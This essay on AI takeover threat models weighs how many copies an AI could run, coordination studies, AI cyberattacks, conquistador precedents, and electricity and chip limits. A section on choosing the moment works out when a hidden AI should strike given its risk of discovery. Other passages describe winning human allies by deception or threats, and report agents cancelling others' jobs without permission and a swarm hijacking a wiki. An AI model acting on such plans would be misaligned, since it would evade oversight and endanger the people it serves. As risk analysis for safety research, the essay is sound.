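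For example, if training takes 10^30 calculations and a copy needs 10^14 per second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year, the computing power used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra and assuming that such a system arrives around 2036. That is over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky compares them to a vast population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and who would give us reason to worry even if none of them was a genius.

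At current prices, 300 million copies would probably be unaffordable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a hard computer-security task, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). That is about $11 an hour, or $96,000 a year for a copy that works without a break. At that price, 300 million copies would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the world economy produces. A million copies would cost $96 billion a year, which the largest technology companies could afford, and each copy would work as many hours as about five full-time workers. The price of a given level of ability has also been falling quickly.

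Unlike a million different experts, a million copies of an AI share the same blind spots, so a trick that beats one, like the ring attack on KataGo, may beat them all.

Karnofsky considers two objections. The first is that people could unplug the servers. He accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but thinks a large population of them would find a way, perhaps with human help, to get computers that people couldn't shut down. The second is that many companies and governments will have AI systems, which should keep each other in check. He replies that this won't help if the systems share aims that differ from ours and are willing to work together. Both replies depend on the systems cooperating, which Karnofsky says he is assuming.

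### Whether the copies would cooperate

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that having the same training and much the same values is not enough to make copies of one model work together well. The researchers gave a programming job either to a single copy or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one job, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both.

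With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single copy's program did. On another job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same model's gap was the smallest of the five, at 3 points. More capable models therefore didn't consistently make better or worse teams.

The copies in a team mostly kept to their own part of the work. They tested the finished program less often than a single copy did, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, which can also keep a crowd of bystanders from helping an injured person. On the sepsis job, the differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap between teams and single copies. Group chats and mutual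 review didn't reliably help. The most effective change was to put one copy in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

This is only modest evidence against Karnofsky's premise. The teams neglected a goal that nobody in particular was responsible for, whereas copies plotting to take power would presumably treat taking power as their main goal. They could appoint a leader, too. The experiment also tested only Anthropic's models.

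Karnofsky's premise is a stronger assumption when it includes AI systems that work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but shared a resource. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents had to divide a computing budget too small for all the researchers' jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

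| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. As the team grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent. By contrast, some other models stopped or shrank each other's jobs without permission several times per test. In a separate test with group bookings, agents almost always received the message about what another user wanted, but they read it before completing the order only about half to two thirds of the time.

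Better organisation also fixed much of this. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the single agent. The leader helped much less in teams of 16, and even 16 is far fewer than the hundreds of millions Karnofsky discusses.

Two copies of a program can match each other's choices without exchanging a message, as *Contests with more than two players* described. This is useful when they need to make the same choice, but it becomes a handicap when they need to spread out. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine identical agents had to share resources that could complete eight jobs. Groups of one model, Sol, completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving all nine agents the same number lowered the average to 5.1, while giving each a different number raised it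 to 7.25. This fix is simple, which suggests that a capable system could easily overcome the problem, at least in small groups.

Large teams of agents have already done difficult work. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used one to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Problems. But those agents worked openly on a task people had set them. Agents plotting against the people who run them would have to organise in secret, and the leaders, shared documents and messages that help teams work could also expose them.

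### Faster thinking and new technology

Thinking faster speeds up only the part of a job that consists of thinking. If a fraction f of the job is thinking, and a machine does that part s times faster than people, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose developing a new technology takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 thinking and 10 building and testing. A machine that thinks 100 times faster finishes in 10.9 days, about nine times faster overall. If building and testing take 50 of the 100 days, it needs 50.5 days, and even infinitely fast thinking would only halve the time. An AI system should therefore gain most from faster thinking in fields such as software and mathematics, where there is little to build. It would gain less when developing new machines or materials, unless it had simulators accurate enough to replace most physical tests.

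Attacks on computer networks consist almost entirely of thinking and typing, so they are a good place to study the effects of speed. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attackers had been using AI agents much more since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later ones may be stealthier.

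In these attacks, speed made old weaknesses more dangerous. A forgotten password that would once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. In Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, points out that AI also helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand in one month. But a fix protects only those who install it, and the NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable.

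The finding that the attacks were not novel applies to criminals using cheap tools, and the best models can already do more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published a week later, describes tests on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Zorz, the successful models did their own research and devised new techniques. The median time fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

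AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and, through a mistake in setting up the network, gave them a better starting position than intended. More importantly, the network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A defender who noticed the intrusion on the first evening could have disconnected the machines long before the 15 hours were up. The test therefore shows that the models can find a way through strong defences, but not whether they could do so while someone was trying to stop them.

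### Small forces that beat large states

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) offers three sixteenth-century conquests as counterexamples to the view that takeover requires more power than the rest of the world combined. Under that view, which Kokotajlo considers too simple, a party must either start out very strong or outgrow everyone else.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
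|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 on landing in 1519 | 168 when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Conquest | The Aztec capital, 1521 | The Inca capital, 1533 | Ports around the Indian Ocean, including Goa and Malacca, 1510–15 |
| Disease | Smallpox struck the capital before the final siege | An epidemic had probably helped to start a civil war | No significant help |
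| Local allies | Most of the army | Many | Some |

Technology helped all three, but guns may have mattered less than people think. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that guns were useful mainly for shock. He ranked steel armour as the most important technology in Cortés's conquest, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, but gave himself only a 20 per cent chance of having the order exactly right. Despite these advantages, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He took the city the following year with a far larger army of local allies.

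The invaders also had more relevant experience. Spaniards had spent nearly thirty years conquering Caribbean islands, while the Aztecs had never fought Europeans. Cortés seized the Aztec emperor, and Pizarro later did the same to the Inca emperor. Their experience was a capability advantage, although it came from practice and not from greater intelligence. An AI system could study thousands of human wars, while people would have no earlier war against AI to study. The system would not have fought such a war before either.

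Readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease, not skill or technology, defeated the Aztecs and Incas. He replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. That is a fair answer, but Afonso's conquests were also the smallest of the three. He captured ports that his ships could supply and defend, had reinforcements from Portugal, and didn't overthrow a large inland empire. Kokotajlo writes that by 1513 Afonso had completed his plan to control the region's trade. But Afonso failed to take Aden that year, which left the Red Sea route open to his competitors, and he didn't secure Hormuz until 1515.

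Local allies were probably the most important factor in Cortés's victory. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, they made up 98 per cent of his army. The Aztecs ruled many of their subjects indirectly, leaving local leaders in place as long as they paid tribute, so those leaders still had armies when they decided to change sides. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire* treats the empire as a case study in hegemony and defection. The 500 Spaniards won as part of a coalition of the Aztecs' enemies, and they ended up ruling that coalition.

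Cortés's reliance on local allies may make the case more worrying as a precedent. Tlaxcala, his main ally, had its own long war with the Aztecs and good reasons to join him. He didn't need superhuman persuasion to recruit people who already wanted to fight, so current chatbots' modest effects on opinion may be a poor guide to how many allies an AI system could find. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could win people over through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. But those people would know what happened to allies like Tlaxcala, while the Tlaxcalans had no such example when they joined Cortés.

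Historians have reason to distrust the dramatic accounts of these events. Gardiner notes that the Spaniards, in their letters and memoirs, presented their conquest as a just war and belittled the people they fought. The story that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god comes from accounts written decades later, and many historians now reject it. The Spaniards also took control more slowly than the famous dates of the conquest suggest. An independent Inca state survived until 1572 and the last Maya kingdom until 1697.

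Kokotajlo picked three successes, so his cases don't show how often such attempts succeed. One attempt that failed was in 1528, when Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida to conquer it, and only four of the expedition's members eventually reached Mexico on foot. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. After reading more history, he said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed. The cases do refute the claim that a small party can never defeat a much larger one without first outgrowing it.

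### Choosing the moment

The games in the earlier sections all began at a set time. A side that can hide its intentions and choose when to start a conflict will fight only when it expects to win. Because of this selection effect, the conflicts that happen favour that side more than a typical possible conflict would.

Suppose an AI system's chance of winning a conflict changes from month to month, and is equally likely to be 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent. If the conflict starts in a random month, the system wins half the time. If it can wait for a month in which its chance is 90 per cent, which takes five months on average, it wins 90 per cent of the time without becoming any more capable. A record of contests that started at random would greatly understate the chances of a system that can choose when to start.

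Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to behave like people before a revolution, most of whom avoid doomed attacks on the government until they see a chance to act together. There might be scattered incidents in the meantime, but he doubts they would lead people to stop using AI. Some incidents have already happened. Paliskara and colleagues cite a swarm of OpenAI agents that hijacked a public wiki in the spring of 2026. The public did not learn of the hijacking until September.

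Waiting is dangerous if people might discover the system. Let d be the chance each month that they do so and shut it down, and suppose the system holds out for a 90 per cent chance of winning. A fifth of the time, the right month has come and it attacks. Otherwise it has to get through another month undetected, so its overall chance of success, V, satisfies:

V = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (1 − d) × V

The table shows the solution for several values of d, and the result if the system attacks as soon as waiting is no longer worth the risk.

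| Monthly risk of discovery | Success if it holds out for 90% | Success with the best rule | Lowest chance it should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| 10% | 64% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 50% | 62% | 50% |

Better detection helps people even if they don't catch the system, because the system has to attack earlier and at worse odds. But it would also make conflicts start sooner.

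A system that expected to lose its position soon would also have strong reason not to wait for ideal conditions. Companies replace their models, often within a year or so, and a new model might have different aims. Rival systems could seize power first, or warn people in return for better treatment.

It might also be wrong about its chances. If it attacks when its estimate is highest, it will tend to pick months in which it has overestimated itself. Suppose its chance of winning is usually 50 per cent, and half the variation in its estimates is error. When it estimates 90 per cent, its true chance will average about 70 per cent, because only half of the 40-point rise is real. Japan chose its moment in 1941, and its surprise attack on Pearl Harbor went largely as planned, but it had misjudged how the United States would respond and lost the war. An AI system would have even less evidence than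 Japan's leaders had, and it couldn't test its plans on people without risking discovery.

Today's systems seem to lack the abilities that this kind of waiting requires. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

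### Electricity, chips and human hands

Running many copies of an AI system takes a lot of electricity. If each copy needs one kilowatt, roughly what a powerful AI chip uses, 300 million copies need 300 gigawatts, about as much as the European Union uses. Even if each chip can run ten copies at once, they need the output of about thirty large nuclear reactors, which would be impossible to hide. A thousand copies would use at most a megawatt, which one ordinary data centre could supply without anyone noticing. An AI system would therefore struggle to have overwhelming numbers and stay hidden, unless people were knowingly running the copies for some other purpose. Karnofsky thinks this exception is the most likely case, because running huge numbers of AI systems will be profitable.

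Chips are a slower constraint. The most advanced ones come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, which depend on machines that a single Dutch company makes. No AI system could quickly replace this supply chain. But chips work for years, so a system that lost access to new ones would stop growing long before its survival was threatened. Cutting the power would stop a data centre immediately, if people knew which one to cut off and still controlled its power supply.

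The need for human labour discussed in the previous section would end if robots could maintain power stations, cables and cooling systems. RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025) warns that combining human-level AI with mobile, dexterous robots could create serious vulnerabilities throughout society, although it expects the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh the risks in many settings.

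### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could kill every human being, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would want to. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

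Extinction turned out to be very hard to achieve. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team concluded that some people would probably survive a nuclear war even if every existing warhead exploded. They couldn't rule out extinction in the other two cases, but thought it would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident.

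Vermeer lists four things an AI system would have to do to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. The team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. The last requirement is the hardest at present, because AI systems still depend on human labour. Vermeer nevertheless considers it plausible that someone could build a system that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

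The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such risks, objects in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that the RAND team considered only three threats, when a much smarter system might find others. The objection is reasonable, but no study could answer it, because researchers can't list threats that nobody has thought of.

The better objection to RAND's study is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million people. An AI system that gained control by forcing a surrender could take as long as it liked over anything it did next. The study therefore provides little evidence about takeover, which doesn't require aiming for extinction or being able to reach every isolated community.

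However, the Dutch example makes takeover look too easy. The bombing came after several days of fighting that had also killed many soldiers, and a German army was already in the country to enforce the surrender. An AI system without its own army would need robots or human followers to enforce a surrender.
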